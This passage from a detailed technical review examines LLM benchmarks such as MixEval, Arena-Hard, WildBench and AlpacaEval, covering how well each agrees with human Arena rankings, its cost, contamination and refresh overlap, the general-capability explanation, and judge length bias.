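The selection spreads out the top models' scores. The five models that led MixEval-Hard in 2024 span 7.9 percentage points on it, while the same models span 4.6 on MixEval. GPT-4o's score falls from 87.9% on MixEval to 64.7% on MixEval-Hard, which leaves more room for better models.

The formula also favours questions with wrong answer keys, because good models tend to be marked wrong on them together. Ni and colleagues give an example from MMLU that asks how many men Elizabeth Taylor divorced. The stored answer is seven, but one of the seven husbands they list died while married to her, so the right answer is six. Two models that answered six were marked wrong. Ni and colleagues count vague wording among the causes of the errors here, and say that faulty annotations were too few to matter. That may be true of MixEval,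 but wrong keys could be more common in MixEval-Hard. If 1% of the 4,000 questions had wrong keys and the draw picked all 40, they would make up 4% of the hard set.

In MixEval-X, Ni and colleagues added a check for incorrect answer keys. They took the questions that leading models most often got wrong and removed those on which most models gave the same "wrong" answer. This catches bad keys but also removes good questions that mislead most models in the same way.

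The models used to select the hard questions also appear in the ranking. A question counts as harder if one of them missed it, so the selection lowers that model's score. Ni and colleagues acknowledge this for the extreme case in which GPT-4 Turbo alone sets the difficulty. Using many models spreads the penalty among them, but a model that took no part in the selection still has a slight advantage.

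### Cost and agreement at release

Ni and colleagues estimated what it would cost to test one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on several benchmarks, and listed each benchmark's Spearman correlation with Arena:

| Test | Correlation with Arena | Cost for one model |
|---|---|---|
| MixEval-Hard | 0.96 | $0.60 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.95 | $24.40 |
| WildBench | 0.95 | $88.90 |
| MixEval | 0.93 | $2.30 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.86 | $25.30 |
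| ARC-Challenge | 0.85 | $0.80 |
| MMLU | 0.83 | $9.40 |
| MT-Bench | 0.80 | $10.10 |

(WildBench uses a model judge, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions with fixed answers.)

MixEval-Hard costs about 6% as much as MMLU and the full MixEval about 24%, though the paper's abstract gives the 6% figure for MixEval. In Ni and colleagues' own figures, AlpacaEval 2.0 and WildBench both have higher correlations than the full MixEval, although the paper claims the top two places for its own tests. The advantage over AlpacaEval 2.0 and WildBench is therefore mostly price. MixEval-Hard matches them at 1/40 to 1/150 of the cost, and without a judge whose biases could affect the result.

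MixEval-Hard is almost 5,000 times cheaper than Arena, based on Ni and colleagues' high estimate of $2,936 for a human ranking. If Arena used only 5,000 votes, roughly the minimum they give elsewhere for a stable score, MixEval-Hard would still be about 400 times cheaper. Testing fifty intermediate versions of a model on MixEval-Hard would cost around $30.

These estimates assume that a model needs 20 tokens to answer a question with a fixed answer. Many newer models write out long reasoning first, and developers usually charge for it. A model that produced 2,000 tokens per question would generate a hundred times as much text as Ni and colleagues allowed for. MixEval would then cost more than sixty cents, but still about 6% as much as MMLU, which would also become more expensive.

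Ni and colleagues also noticed that scores on their tests rise roughly in a straight line with Arena scores, so that one can be used to estimate the other. For the 34 models in their results that have both, the best-fitting line is

Arena score ≈ 806 + 7.3 × MixEval-Hard score

One percentage point on MixEval-Hard corresponds to about seven Arena points. The fitted line's typical error is 18 Arena points and its largest is 59, for Claude 3 Haiku, so it can roughly place a new model in the ranking but can't separate top models with similar scores.

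MixEval can also test base models, which Arena can't. These models have learned to continue text but have not yet had the further training that makes them answer like chatbots, so visitors could not sensibly vote on their replies. Ni and colleagues gave base models five worked examples before each question and found a correlation of 0.95 between their scores and those of the chat models made from them. A developer can therefore use a base model's score as an early indication of how the finished chatbot will score.

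They also suggested that the first stage of training may influence human preferences more than the later ones. The 0.95 is weak support for this, because both sets of scores come from MixEval. Later training can change the tone, length and helpfulness of a model's answers, which people notice when they vote, but these changes would barely affect its MixEval score.

### Refreshing the questions

To limit contamination, Ni and colleagues planned to replace the questions regularly by drawing a new batch of queries from the 2 million and rerunning the matching, which takes under a minute. MixEval-Hard takes longer because several models have to answer the new questions before their difficulty can be scored. With GPT-4 Turbo alone, it takes about two minutes.

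Refreshing the benchmark is only useful if scores from different versions are comparable. To test this, Ni and colleagues made five versions of MixEval and ran five models on each. On average, a model's score had a standard deviation of only 0.36 percentage points across versions. If every version had 4,000 entirely new questions, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.6 points for a model that gets 80% right.

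The variation between versions is still enough to reorder models with close scores. On the published leaderboard, Mistral-Small leads Claude 3 Haiku by 1.5 points (81.2% to 79.7%). Averaged over the five versions, its lead is only 0.25 points (80.57% to 80.32%).

The 0.36 figure also applies only to the full MixEval. MixEval-Hard has a quarter as many questions, and most of the stronger models score around 50% on it, where chance variation is greatest. If all the questions were new, the standard deviation would be about 1.6 points, or roughly 12 Arena points on the line above.

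How different are the versions from each other? Ni and colleagues report that 85% of the questions are unique, which sounds as if 15% of each version were repeated. But they calculate the figure over the two versions combined. If X and Y are the sets of questions in two versions, then

R = (|X − Y| + |Y − X|) / |X ∪ Y|

The numerator is the number of questions that appear in only one version, and the denominator is the number that appear in either. If two 4,000-question versions share s questions, then R = (8,000 − 2s) / (8,000 − s). Setting R to 0.8505, the exact figure, gives s ≈ 1,040, so about 26% of the questions in one version also appear in the other.

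The queries, by contrast, are almost all new each time. Their R is 99.71%, so if each version started from 4,000 queries, two versions would have only about 23 in common. Different queries keep leading to the same questions because the pool is finite and some of its items are close to many queries. Two random draws of 4,000 questions from a pool of about 15,400 would produce the same overlap of 1,040. If each version were drawn this way, a model trained on five published versions could have seen up to 78% of the sixth.

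A more basic weakness is that every question was already public, along with its answer, before it entered MixEval. A developer whose training data includes TriviaQA and MMLU has contaminated every version, including those that Ni and colleagues haven't drawn yet. Drawing new questions from the pool protects against training on a particular MixEval release, but that is probably the smaller risk. Ni and colleagues didn't publish the raw web queries, partly because some may be toxic or contain private information, and partly because the queries would make future versions easier to predict. Withholding the queries doesn't hide the questions in the pool.

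Ni and colleagues list two other ways to update the test. They could extract fresh queries from a newer edition of Common Crawl, which would bring in new topics but match them to existing questions, or they could add newly released benchmarks to the pool. Only the new benchmarks would supply questions that models could not have seen in older ones, and this depends on other people continuing to write them. In MixEval-X, Ni and colleagues say that refreshing the data reduces contamination but does not fully resolve it.

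### MixEval-X

MixEval-X, released in October 2024, applies the approach to models that handle images, video, audio and actions. It covers eight combinations of input and output, but the original method works for only three of them:

| Task | Questions (hard version) | Grading |
|---|---|---|
| Image to text | 2,000 (1,000) | Stored answers |
| Video to text | 2,000 (1,000) | Stored answers |
| Audio to text | 1,000 (500) | Stored answers |
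| Text to action, image to action | 100 each | Model judge with a reference answer |
| Text to image, video or audio | 200 each | Human votes |

Ni and colleagues could again match web queries to existing questions about images, videos and audio. The audio pool was smaller because researchers had made fewer audio benchmarks.

No comparable pool existed for the other five, so a language model rewrites web queries as clear and suitably difficult tasks, then checks the results for errors and departures from the user's original intent. In the action tasks, the model being tested is given a description or picture of a situation and plans a series of commands to carry out a request. Other models draft the reference answers, which people can review, and GPT-4o grades each plan from 0 to 10. In the generation tasks, the model being tested creates an image, video or sound and then edits it on request.

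The generation tasks have no fixed answers, so Ni and colleagues went back to paying people to compare the results. They hired 700 to 800 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and calculated ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, as Arena does. MixEval-X therefore supplies realistic prompts for these tasks, but scoring the results is not cheap. Ni and colleagues also tried using models to judge the images. The judges' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.78 with the human ranking, while the correlations between judges were 0.85 to 0.95, so the judges may share a bias. Desai and colleagues gave the same warning based on text benchmarks.

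The headline correlation of 0.98 comes from the image-to-text task, the only one with voting sites stable enough for a comparison. The full version's Spearman correlation was 0.981 with the site Vision Arena and 0.963 with Arena's image ranking. The hard version scored lower on both, at 0.945 and 0.950, although on text it had agreed better with human votes than the full version (0.96 against 0.93). This reversal suggests that choosing harder questions does not reliably improve agreement, and that the difference on text may be partly luck.

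### The project since 2024

MixEval's developers promised on its software page to update the questions every month. Most scores on the leaderboard come from the first version, dated 1 June 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the lead later that month with 68.05% on MixEval-Hard and 89.9% on MixEval. The developers planned to add scores from later versions to the same leaderboard because, they said, versions differ so little. That is reasonable for MixEval if the gaps between models' scores are larger than about a point, but they had no published measurement to support it for MixEval-Hard.

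A second version followed on 11 August 2024. *Evaluating Open LLMs with MixEval*, by philschmid, offered modified software that could test a model during or after training with a single command, and used the August version as its example. The software's copy of Ni and colleagues' data contains the June and August versions, and had no third version seven months after the August upload.

Ni and colleagues' software seems to have been dormant for some time. An undated page on SourcePulse, a site that tracks programming projects, lists the last code change as a year old and shows no new problem reports or proposed changes in the previous 30 days. The page apparently dates from between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Its summary describes the project as actively maintained, but the activity record is better evidence.

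MixEval-X lasted longer. According to the software page of MixEval-X (2024), LMMs-Eval, a shared program for testing models on images, video and audio, has included its three question-answering tasks since December 2024. Researchers can therefore still run those tasks without relying on the original developers. The page recommends hiring people to grade generated video or audio. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for 2025 as a "Spotlight", a distinction for selected papers.

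Anyone who runs the text version of MixEval in late 2026 is probably using questions drawn in mid-2024 from even older benchmarks. Developers have had more than two years to include these questions in training data, intentionally or not, without the monthly replacement that Ni and colleagues designed to limit this contamination.

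## Why matched questions track human rankings

MixEval has no tasks like writing a letter or giving advice, yet in 2024 its ranking of models was similar to the one produced by Arena's voters. Ni and colleagues attribute this to two features of the test. Its questions cover topics in roughly the proportions that people ask about them, and its answers are graded against stored answers, so a judge's preferences don't affect the scores. The agreement could also arise without matched questions. If models differ mainly in one general capability, any test that is broad and hard enough will rank them in nearly the same order as people do.

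If topics matter most, test builders should keep collecting real queries and matching questions to them. If general capability matters most, they can skip that work, but the test's rankings will differ from human rankings wherever people's preferences depend on something else.

### The evidence for matching

Ni and colleagues compared MixEval with two other mixtures from the same pool of benchmarks. One took the same share of its questions from each benchmark as MixEval but chose them at random. The other took the same number of questions from every benchmark. Both had clearly lower correlations with Arena than MixEval, and the proportional mixture did barely better than the equal one. So the gain came from the choice of individual questions, not from how many each benchmark supplied.

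The MixEval paper also compared ten of its source benchmarks with the part of each that ended up in MixEval. Every matched subset had a higher correlation with Arena than the whole benchmark did. For four of them (BoolQ, AGIEval, SIQA and PIQA), the correlation rose by more than 40%.

The subset results are weaker evidence than they seem. Ni and colleagues took the scores for whole benchmarks from public leaderboards but ran their own tests on the subsets, so the two sets of correlations probably cover different models and grading methods. BoolQ's correlation was much higher on the matched subset, but the whole benchmark consists of yes/no questions that people typed into Google. These were already close to real queries, so matching had little to improve, and a change in the models compared seems a more likely reason for the rise.

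The comparison of mixtures is more convincing, since Ni and colleagues presumably ran the same models on all three. But besides changing the topics, matching favours questions worded the way people write on the web, and its length limit excludes items with long passages. A random draw may include more awkward items and do worse as a result.

### Where topic falls short

Breadth does seem to help. Ten of the 13 general benchmarks that Ni and colleagues examined had a correlation above 0.5 with Arena, compared with one of the eight that cover a single domain. However, that one is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and it reached 0.78. BoolQ, whose topics are among the closest to real queries, reached only 0.37. (The yes/no format may be partly to blame, because a model that guesses gets half the answers right.)

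Difficulty probably matters too. ARC, a set of school science questions, has an easy and a challenging version on similar topics. Their correlations with Arena differ markedly, and Ni and colleagues think difficulty is the likely reason. They accept that topic coverage can't fully explain the correlations, because a matched subset covers fewer topics than the benchmark it came from but correlates better with Arena.

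MixEval's results also suggest that the topics need not match very closely. MixEval imitates web queries, which are less technical than Arena's prompts, but its rankings still agreed with Arena's. MixEval-Hard even correlated slightly better with Arena's overall ranking than Arena's English-only ranking did.

Better questions can raise the correlation without any matching. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) describes a method that removes three kinds of question from a benchmark: most of those that all the leading open models answer correctly with high confidence, those they can answer from the options alone, and some of those that nearly duplicate each other. On 29 models, this raised ARC's Pearson correlation with Arena from 0.783 to 0.845, although it removed 69% of the questions. Removing the same number at random gave a correlation of 0.774.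 With filtering, the correlation rose much less for MMLU (0.764 to 0.776) and fell slightly for CommonsenseQA (0.666 to 0.660), so such filtering can account for some of MixEval's gain but probably not all of it.

### One main dimension of capability

To see how much models differ along a single dimension, researchers make a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then look for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component, and calculate its share of the total variation. If k benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, that share is

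(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Twelve unrelated benchmarks would give about 8% and twelve interchangeable ones 100%.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found a share of 79.4% for 96 model configurations (each a model at one setting, such as high reasoning effort) on twelve benchmarks. The benchmarks ranged from graduate-level science to paid professional work, and every pair correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, but this is not independent confirmation because the scores come from the same leaderboard, Artificial Analysis. An early study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found 66%, compared with 40% to 50% for people taking intelligence tests.

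Other analyses find more than one dimension. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) identified three: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that two were enough to describe most of the variation among 84 models on 133 benchmarks. In Zhu's data, three factors predicted a benchmark left out of the analysis slightly better than one did, although the advantage disappeared with some prediction methods.

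The main dimension is strong partly because these studies compare old models with new ones. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for half of the variation in the main factor. That factor explains 74.5% of the variation that benchmarks have in common, but only about 60% after removing the effect of date. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) suggests that the dimension is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024 but 64% for those from September 2024 onwards, after developers began training models to reason at length. The 64% figure comes from only four models, and Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026 shows no such drop.

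Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two reasons why a single dimension might dominate. One underlying ability may improve everything at once, or many separate abilities may rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the second explanation in a smaller dimension that separates Anthropic's Claude models from others. Models at the Claude end do well at multi-step computer tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics.

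Relying on a proxy would be riskier if answering trivia and giving advice were separate abilities, because trivia scores would then predict the quality of advice only as long as developers kept improving both.

### What a general dimension predicts for MixEval

Suppose a test's scores have a correlation of a with general capability, and Arena's have a correlation of b. If everything else that affects the two rankings is unrelated, the correlation between the test and Arena is a × b. With a = 0.85 and b = 0.95, it is 0.81. Averaging k such tests cancels out some of what is peculiar to each, so the average has a higher correlation with general capability:

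a(k) = √(k a² / (1 + (k − 1)a²))

For five tests this is 0.96, which raises the correlation with Arena to 0.92. A mixture of tests can therefore correlate better with Arena than its individual tests do, even without matched questions.

MixEval's results look much like this. Ni and colleagues published separate scores for the five largest groups of questions, and for the 34 models that also have an Arena score they give these Spearman correlations:

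| Questions from | Share of MixEval | Correlation with Arena |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 31.2% | 0.83 |
| MMLU (exam questions on 57 topics) | 21.4% | 0.92 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 12.4% | 0.85 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 7.4% | 0.81 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday common sense) | 5.3% | 0.80 |
| All of MixEval | 100% | 0.93 |

Questions that ask a model to choose how a text continues are very different from most chatbot requests, but they still rank the models fairly well. The MMLU questions alone do almost as well as the whole test, so the exact mix of sources adds little. But the table covers only matched questions, so it can't show how well unmatched ones would have ranked the same models.

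A model's score on a benchmark depends partly on how much practice it has had at that kind of task. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, ranked models differently at first but largely agreed once every model had been through the same preparation. MixEval draws questions from 18 benchmarks, which makes practice at any one of them less likely to decide the ranking.

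The questions in *LiveBench* (2024) have fixed answers and were not matched to user queries, but its scores still had a correlation of 0.91 with Arena. This is close to MixEval's 0.93, which supports the general-capability explanation.

In the results reported in *Auto-Arena* (2024), being broad or hard was evidently not enough for a benchmark to track human rankings closely. Across nine models, the correlation with Arena's English ranking was only 0.56 for MMLU, 0.37 for GPQA (difficult science questions), and −0.15 for the average of the benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Three tests that use open-ended prompts and a model judge reached 0.82 to 0.86 on the same models. These figures are very imprecise because they come from only nine models, and the 95% interval for MMLU runs from about −0.2 to 0.9.

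### Benchmarks and paid human ratings

Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, tested the link between benchmarks and human judgement directly. They ran four of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, on 160 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks. They also paid 2,104 people to compare the models' answers with GPT-3.5's. The comparisons covered 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 longer conversations. At least three people rated each comparison on a scale from 1 (the Llama answer is much better) to 7 (the GPT-3.5 answer is much better).

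Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings, including some that are unlike what people ask chatbots. Two of the best predictors were a word-sorting task and a set of questions about the colours of objects. OpenBookQA, a question-answering benchmark, was among the weak predictors even though it is closer to chatbot use, and the human ratings for open question answering did not correlate with most benchmarks.

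This fits the general-capability explanation, but the study was unlikely to find anything else because the four models differ mainly in size. If people and benchmarks both favour bigger models, every benchmark will rank the four in the same order as people do, whatever it measures. Meta also trained them in much the same way, so their tone and habits probably vary less than those of models from different companies. Differences in tone and habits can change a model's Arena ranking without changing its benchmark scores.

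Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted each model's ratings from those of the other three, and most predictions were close. However, they had about 150 benchmark scores per model and only three models to fit, so many different sets of weights would have fitted perfectly. They warn against reading too much into the result. They describe three underlying dimensions in the correlations between benchmarks and ratings, but data from four models can never produce more than three dimensions.

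There were exceptions. Ratings for safety and for resisting harmful or dishonest requests correlated negatively with most benchmarks, and ratings for help with language showed no correlation.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

An experiment could check whether topics matter by comparing two tests drawn from the same pool, with the same number of questions and equal difficulty. One test would contain the questions closest to real queries, and the other would contain those furthest from them. Each would be used to rank the same models, preferably ones of similar overall strength. If the matched test agreed better with Arena, its topics would explain the difference. If both tests agreed with Arena equally well, general capability would be the more likely explanation for the agreement. Ni and colleagues came close to this experiment with their random mixtures, but they did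 not equalize difficulty.

One could also match one test to Arena's coding prompts and another to its everyday questions, then check whether each predicts the ranking for its own part of Arena better than the other does. If general capability alone explained the agreement with Arena, there would be no reason to expect this. Li and colleagues' results for Arena-Hard-Auto hint at it, since the ranking from that benchmark's difficult prompts agreed better with Arena's ranking for hard prompts than with its general English ranking.

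Arena's ranking varies with the subject. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) recalculated it for different categories of prompt and found the largest departure from the overall ranking in data processing and analysis. Some models were also unusually good at complex coding tasks, but these tasks account for a small share of the votes, so being good at them barely changes a model's overall rank. A proxy can therefore get a small category wrong and still approximate the overall ranking, but it would be a poor guide to choosing a model for that category.

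Questions on the right subject may still not track human rankings if the task is different. In *Copilot Arena* (2025), programmers chose between models' suggestions while writing code. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with Arena's coding ranking and 0.48 with its general one, but 0.1 or less with most of the coding benchmarks that have fixed answers. Those benchmarks also test coding, but solving a self-contained problem is a different task from completing someone's half-written program. The comparison covers at most ten models, so the gap between 0.1 and 0.62 could be partly due to chance.

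The evidence suggests that general capability explains most of MixEval's agreement with Arena across a wide range of models. The choice of questions probably adds to the agreement, but it is unclear how much of this comes from their topics rather than their difficulty or wording.

### Reweighting the questions

Changing which questions count most makes little difference to the order of widely spaced models, as one would expect if only general capability mattered. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, rescored five benchmarks using only questions that did not favour particular families of models, keeping the balance of subjects and difficulty the same. The new rankings had Kendall correlations of 0.900 to 0.948 with the originals, so at least 95% of pairs stayed in the same order. The pairs that changed places tended to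 be near-ties, and Zheng and Yang advise against trusting a lead of less than one percentage point without checking that it remains after such rescoring.

Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, explain one way the choice of questions affects a ranking. A model tends to get similar questions all right or all wrong, so ten questions on nearly the same point provide less information than ten on different points. An ordinary average still weights every question equally. Accounting for the similarity between questions changed the order of models on major benchmarks.

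The choice of questions matters more when the target is preference. The method that Gutierrez and colleagues used gives each question a weight and scores a model by adding up the weights of the questions it answers correctly. It then adjusts the weights to reduce

Σ log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two models and the sum covers all pairs in which the preference ranking puts model i above model j. A pair in the right order by a wide margin adds almost nothing to the sum, and a pair in the wrong order adds a lot.

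For models with at least 70 billion parameters, using matched questions raised the correlation with one preference ranking from 0.154 to 0.707. The best single task out of 52 reached 0.492, well above the average of all of them. Two existing methods for shortening benchmarks reached only 0.147 and 0.200 because they select questions that predict the benchmark's total score, and such questions can be poor predictors of human preferences.

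This is the best evidence against the idea that any broad test will do, but it doesn't show that topics are what matters, because the weights came from reward models' preferences, not from similarity to real queries. The method also needs some tasks that already track the target ranking. For a second reward model, whose ranking was almost unrelated to the ordinary average (0.044), the weighted score reached only 0.333, barely better than the best single task (0.306). Learning good weights took about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions, a step that MixEval's matching doesn't need. As few as 20 models could be enough, but Gutierrez and colleagues could only tell which 20 afterwards.

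### Same topic, different task

About 65% of MixEval and 66% of MixEval-Hard come from TriviaQA, MMLU and DROP. Most of the questions therefore require recalling a fact, choosing from listed options or finding information in a passage.

One prompt in Schaeffer and colleagues' study asks for a friendlier version of a sentence telling someone to stop parking in the writer's space. MixEval could match this prompt only to a question on the same subject, perhaps about parking rules, and a model could answer that question correctly and still write a stiff or insulting sentence. The prompt belongs to the language-help category, where most benchmarks failed to predict people's ratings.

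Grading against a stored answer loses still more information. It shows whether a model named the right city, but not whether the explanation was clear, the reply too long or the tone suited to someone who had just lost a job. It also can't reward a model for noticing that a question rests on a mistake, or for asking what the person wants before giving advice. Arena's voters see all of this. *LiveBench* suggests that Google's Gemini 1.5 models may have done better on Arena than on its own test because people liked the style of their answers.

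Two models in Ni and colleagues' results show how far knowledge and human preference can diverge. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 85.2% of the trivia questions correctly, compared with 71.7% for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, and it also scored higher on MixEval overall (79.7% to 75.0%). Yet LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct was 51 points ahead on Arena, which corresponds to winning about 57% of their head-to-head comparisons. Style may explain part of that lead, but not necessarily all of it, because LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct also scored slightly higher on MixEval-Hard.

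More matching can't fill these gaps if the pool has no suitable questions. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) examined which concepts become active inside a model as it reads questions from ten benchmarks, five of which are also in MixEval's pool. A few concepts, such as English football, came up very often. The rarest included how an assistant should keep professional boundaries in role-play and how it refers to what the user has written. Both concern the conversation itself, which is hard to test with a trivia or exam question.

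MixEval can rank models well without testing these skills because developers who build more capable models usually also train them to answer more helpfully. This later training seems to have little effect on how MixEval orders the models, since the correlation between base models and their chat versions is 0.95.

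## Real user prompts graded by a language model

A test graded by a language model can include a request for a letter to a landlord, which MixEval has to replace with a question that has a fixed answer. However, the score then depends on the judge's biases and on whether the prompts reveal differences between models.

MT-Bench (2023), one of the earliest tests of this kind, consists of 80 hand-written questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, role-play, coding and mathematics. GPT-4 marks each answer from 1 to 10. MT-Bench has too few questions and too coarse a scale to separate most pairs of models. Arena-Hard has more prompts, takes them from real users, and has the judge compare two answers. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) is a software package that runs several tests of this kind, including MT-Bench.

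### How Arena-Hard chooses its prompts

Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard with BenchBuilder, a procedure that automatically selects prompts from a large collection. They began with 200,000 Arena prompts and removed duplicates, non-English prompts and multi-turn conversations. They then computed an embedding for each prompt, as MixEval does for its queries, and used a clustering program to sort the prompts into 4,000 topics.

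GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt against seven criteria:

- It asks for a specific, well-defined output.
- It requires knowledge of a particular field.
- It has several parts or levels.
- It requires problem-solving.
- It calls for creativity.
- It needs a technically accurate answer.
- It relates to real-world uses.

A prompt's quality score is the number of criteria it meets. "Yo, what up my brother" meets none. A question about who was US president in 1975 meets four, a physics problem about an accelerating aeroplane meets six, and a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video meets all seven. BenchBuilder discards prompts that score below six and topics that average below five. More than 500 topics remained. Li and colleagues picked 250 of them at random and took two prompts from each to make the 500-prompt benchmark.

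Selecting the prompts cost about $500. Using Llama 3 70B, an open model, to check the criteria would have cost about $45, and a benchmark built that way agreed with Arena equally well on ten models. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo's labels for 200 prompts with the majority vote of three other leading models and found 85.6% agreement. This comparison would miss any mistakes that all the models share.

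### How the judge scores a model

The model being tested answers all 500 prompts, and a judge model compares each answer with a fixed baseline model's answer to the same prompt. In the original version, the judge was GPT-4 Turbo and the baseline was GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then rates the pair on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. It judges every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, so each tested model gets 1,000 verdicts.

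The Bradley-Terry model turns the verdicts into a win rate against the baseline, counting a large loss more than a narrow one. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 79.3% and GPT-4o 79.2%, each plus or minus about two points. Testing one model cost about $20.

Li and colleagues report two main correlations with Arena, 93.2% and 98.6%, which differ in both the human ranking and the scores they compare. Their results for the same 20 models show how each change affects agreement:

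| Arena ranking used as reference | Arena-Hard scores | Spearman correlation | Pairs in the wrong order (of 190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All English prompts | Unadjusted | 0.932 | 19 |
| Hard English prompts | Unadjusted | 0.967 | 12 |
| Hard English prompts, style-controlled | Unadjusted | 0.949 | 14 |
| Hard English prompts, style-controlled | Style-controlled | 0.986 | 6 |

The last column is derived from the Kendall correlations. Style control helps only when applied to both the votes and the verdicts. The 98.6% figure therefore describes how well Arena-Hard predicts the ranking on hard prompts after controlling for length and formatting. For predicting the ordinary English leaderboard, the relevant figure is 93.2%.

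### Random prompts against filtered prompts

To test whether the filtering matters, Li and colleagues also ran BenchBuilder on 150,000 queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They compared 250 of the filtered prompts with 250 random ones, using the same judge. The ranking from the filtered prompts had a 91.5% correlation with Arena's, compared with 45.5% for the random prompts.

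The published percentages are consistent with a comparison of only ten models, so the 45.5% is imprecise. But a similar test with 20 models gave much the same result. Two random samples of 500 Arena prompts reached 64.7% and 72.5%, while Arena-Hard reached 94.7%.

A model judge that grades a random sample of ordinary requests does not reproduce Arena's ranking, which is surprising because that ranking comes from people's votes on unfiltered requests. Arena has far more votes per model than a benchmark has prompts, but chance is probably not the main reason for the disagreement. If the comparison covered ten models and the agreement figures count only the pairs that Arena separates, the random WildChat prompts separated 34 of the 45 pairs with confidence and put nine of those in the opposite order to Arena. The filtered prompts separated 39 pairs and put all of them in the same order as Arena.

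The judge was thus often confidently wrong on ordinary prompts. One plausible explanation is that when two models both handle a simple request correctly, the verdict depends on length, tone and layout, and the judge's preferences on these can differ from people's. On a difficult request, one answer is more often clearly better, so the judge and the voters are more likely to agree.

The filtering makes the benchmark less representative. GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled only 17.9% of 75,000 Arena prompts as meeting six or more criteria. Topics such as "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored low. The request for a letter to a landlord would probably count as specific and realistic, but it needs little technical accuracy or problem-solving, so BenchBuilder would probably discard it. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) found in *WildBench* that coding and debugging make up more than 57% of Arena-Hard.

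Arena-Hard therefore tests models on the kinds of prompts where they differ most and relies on their order being similar on other prompts. This works well for an overall ranking because models differ mainly in general capability. It is riskier for choosing between two similar models for a job unrelated to code.

### WildBench: difficult tasks in their usual proportions

Lin and colleagues wanted difficult prompts without losing the usual mix of tasks. They started with a million WildChat conversations and removed near-duplicates, non-English and toxic conversations, and queries that were very short or very long. They also kept only one conversation per device. Three models rated the difficulty of the remaining tasks. Lin and colleagues dropped those that all three rated easy, then sampled 1,500 with roughly the same mix of task types as WildChat. Human reviewers reduced these to 1,024.

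Every task has its own checklist of five to ten questions, which GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted and people reviewed. For example, one user wanted a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words about the G20 summit, with references to ancient Indian history. Its checklist covers the length, the poetic language and the historical references. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, uses the checklist to analyse an answer before grading it. Without the checklists, the Pearson correlation with Arena fell from 0.925 to 0.905.

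WildBench produces two scores. For WB-Score, the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10. For WB-Reward, the judge compares the answer with those of three baseline models, one strong, one average and one weak. The answer gets 1 point if it is much better, 0.5 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 if slightly worse and −1 if much worse. In an optional version, a slight win becomes a tie if the winning answer is more than 500 characters longer.

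None of WB-Reward, WB-Score and Arena-Hard is clearly better than the others at matching Arena's rankings. On all 14 models that Lin and colleagues compared, the Spearman correlations with Arena's ranking for hard English prompts were 0.978 for WB-Reward, 0.965 for Arena-Hard and 0.943 for WB-Score. Lin and colleagues highlight Pearson correlations of 0.98 for WB-Reward, 0.95 for WB-Score and 0.91 for Arena-Hard, but these cover only six leading models. With so few models, the usual 95% confidence interval for 0.91 would run from about 0.4 to 0.99.

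WildBench thus matches Arena-Hard with a more natural mix of tasks. Its prompts come from the same collection as the random sample that reached only 45.5%. This suggests the random prompts did badly because many were too easy, not because they covered everyday subjects. The comparison is loose, since the two experiments also differed in their models, reference rankings and instructions to the judge.

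### Longer answers and AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, most of them simpler. They include "What is the capital of Australia?" and more than 20 requests for recipes. The second version uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. For each prompt, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better than the baseline's, and the average probability is the model's win rate.

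Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily answer length could change the result. Telling the baseline model to answer "with as much detail as possible" raised its win rate against its own normal answers from 50% to 64.3%, while telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

Their remedy is a regression, a statistical fit that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to the verdicts. For model m, baseline b and prompt x, it predicts

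P(m wins) = logistic(θ_m − θ_b + φ × tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

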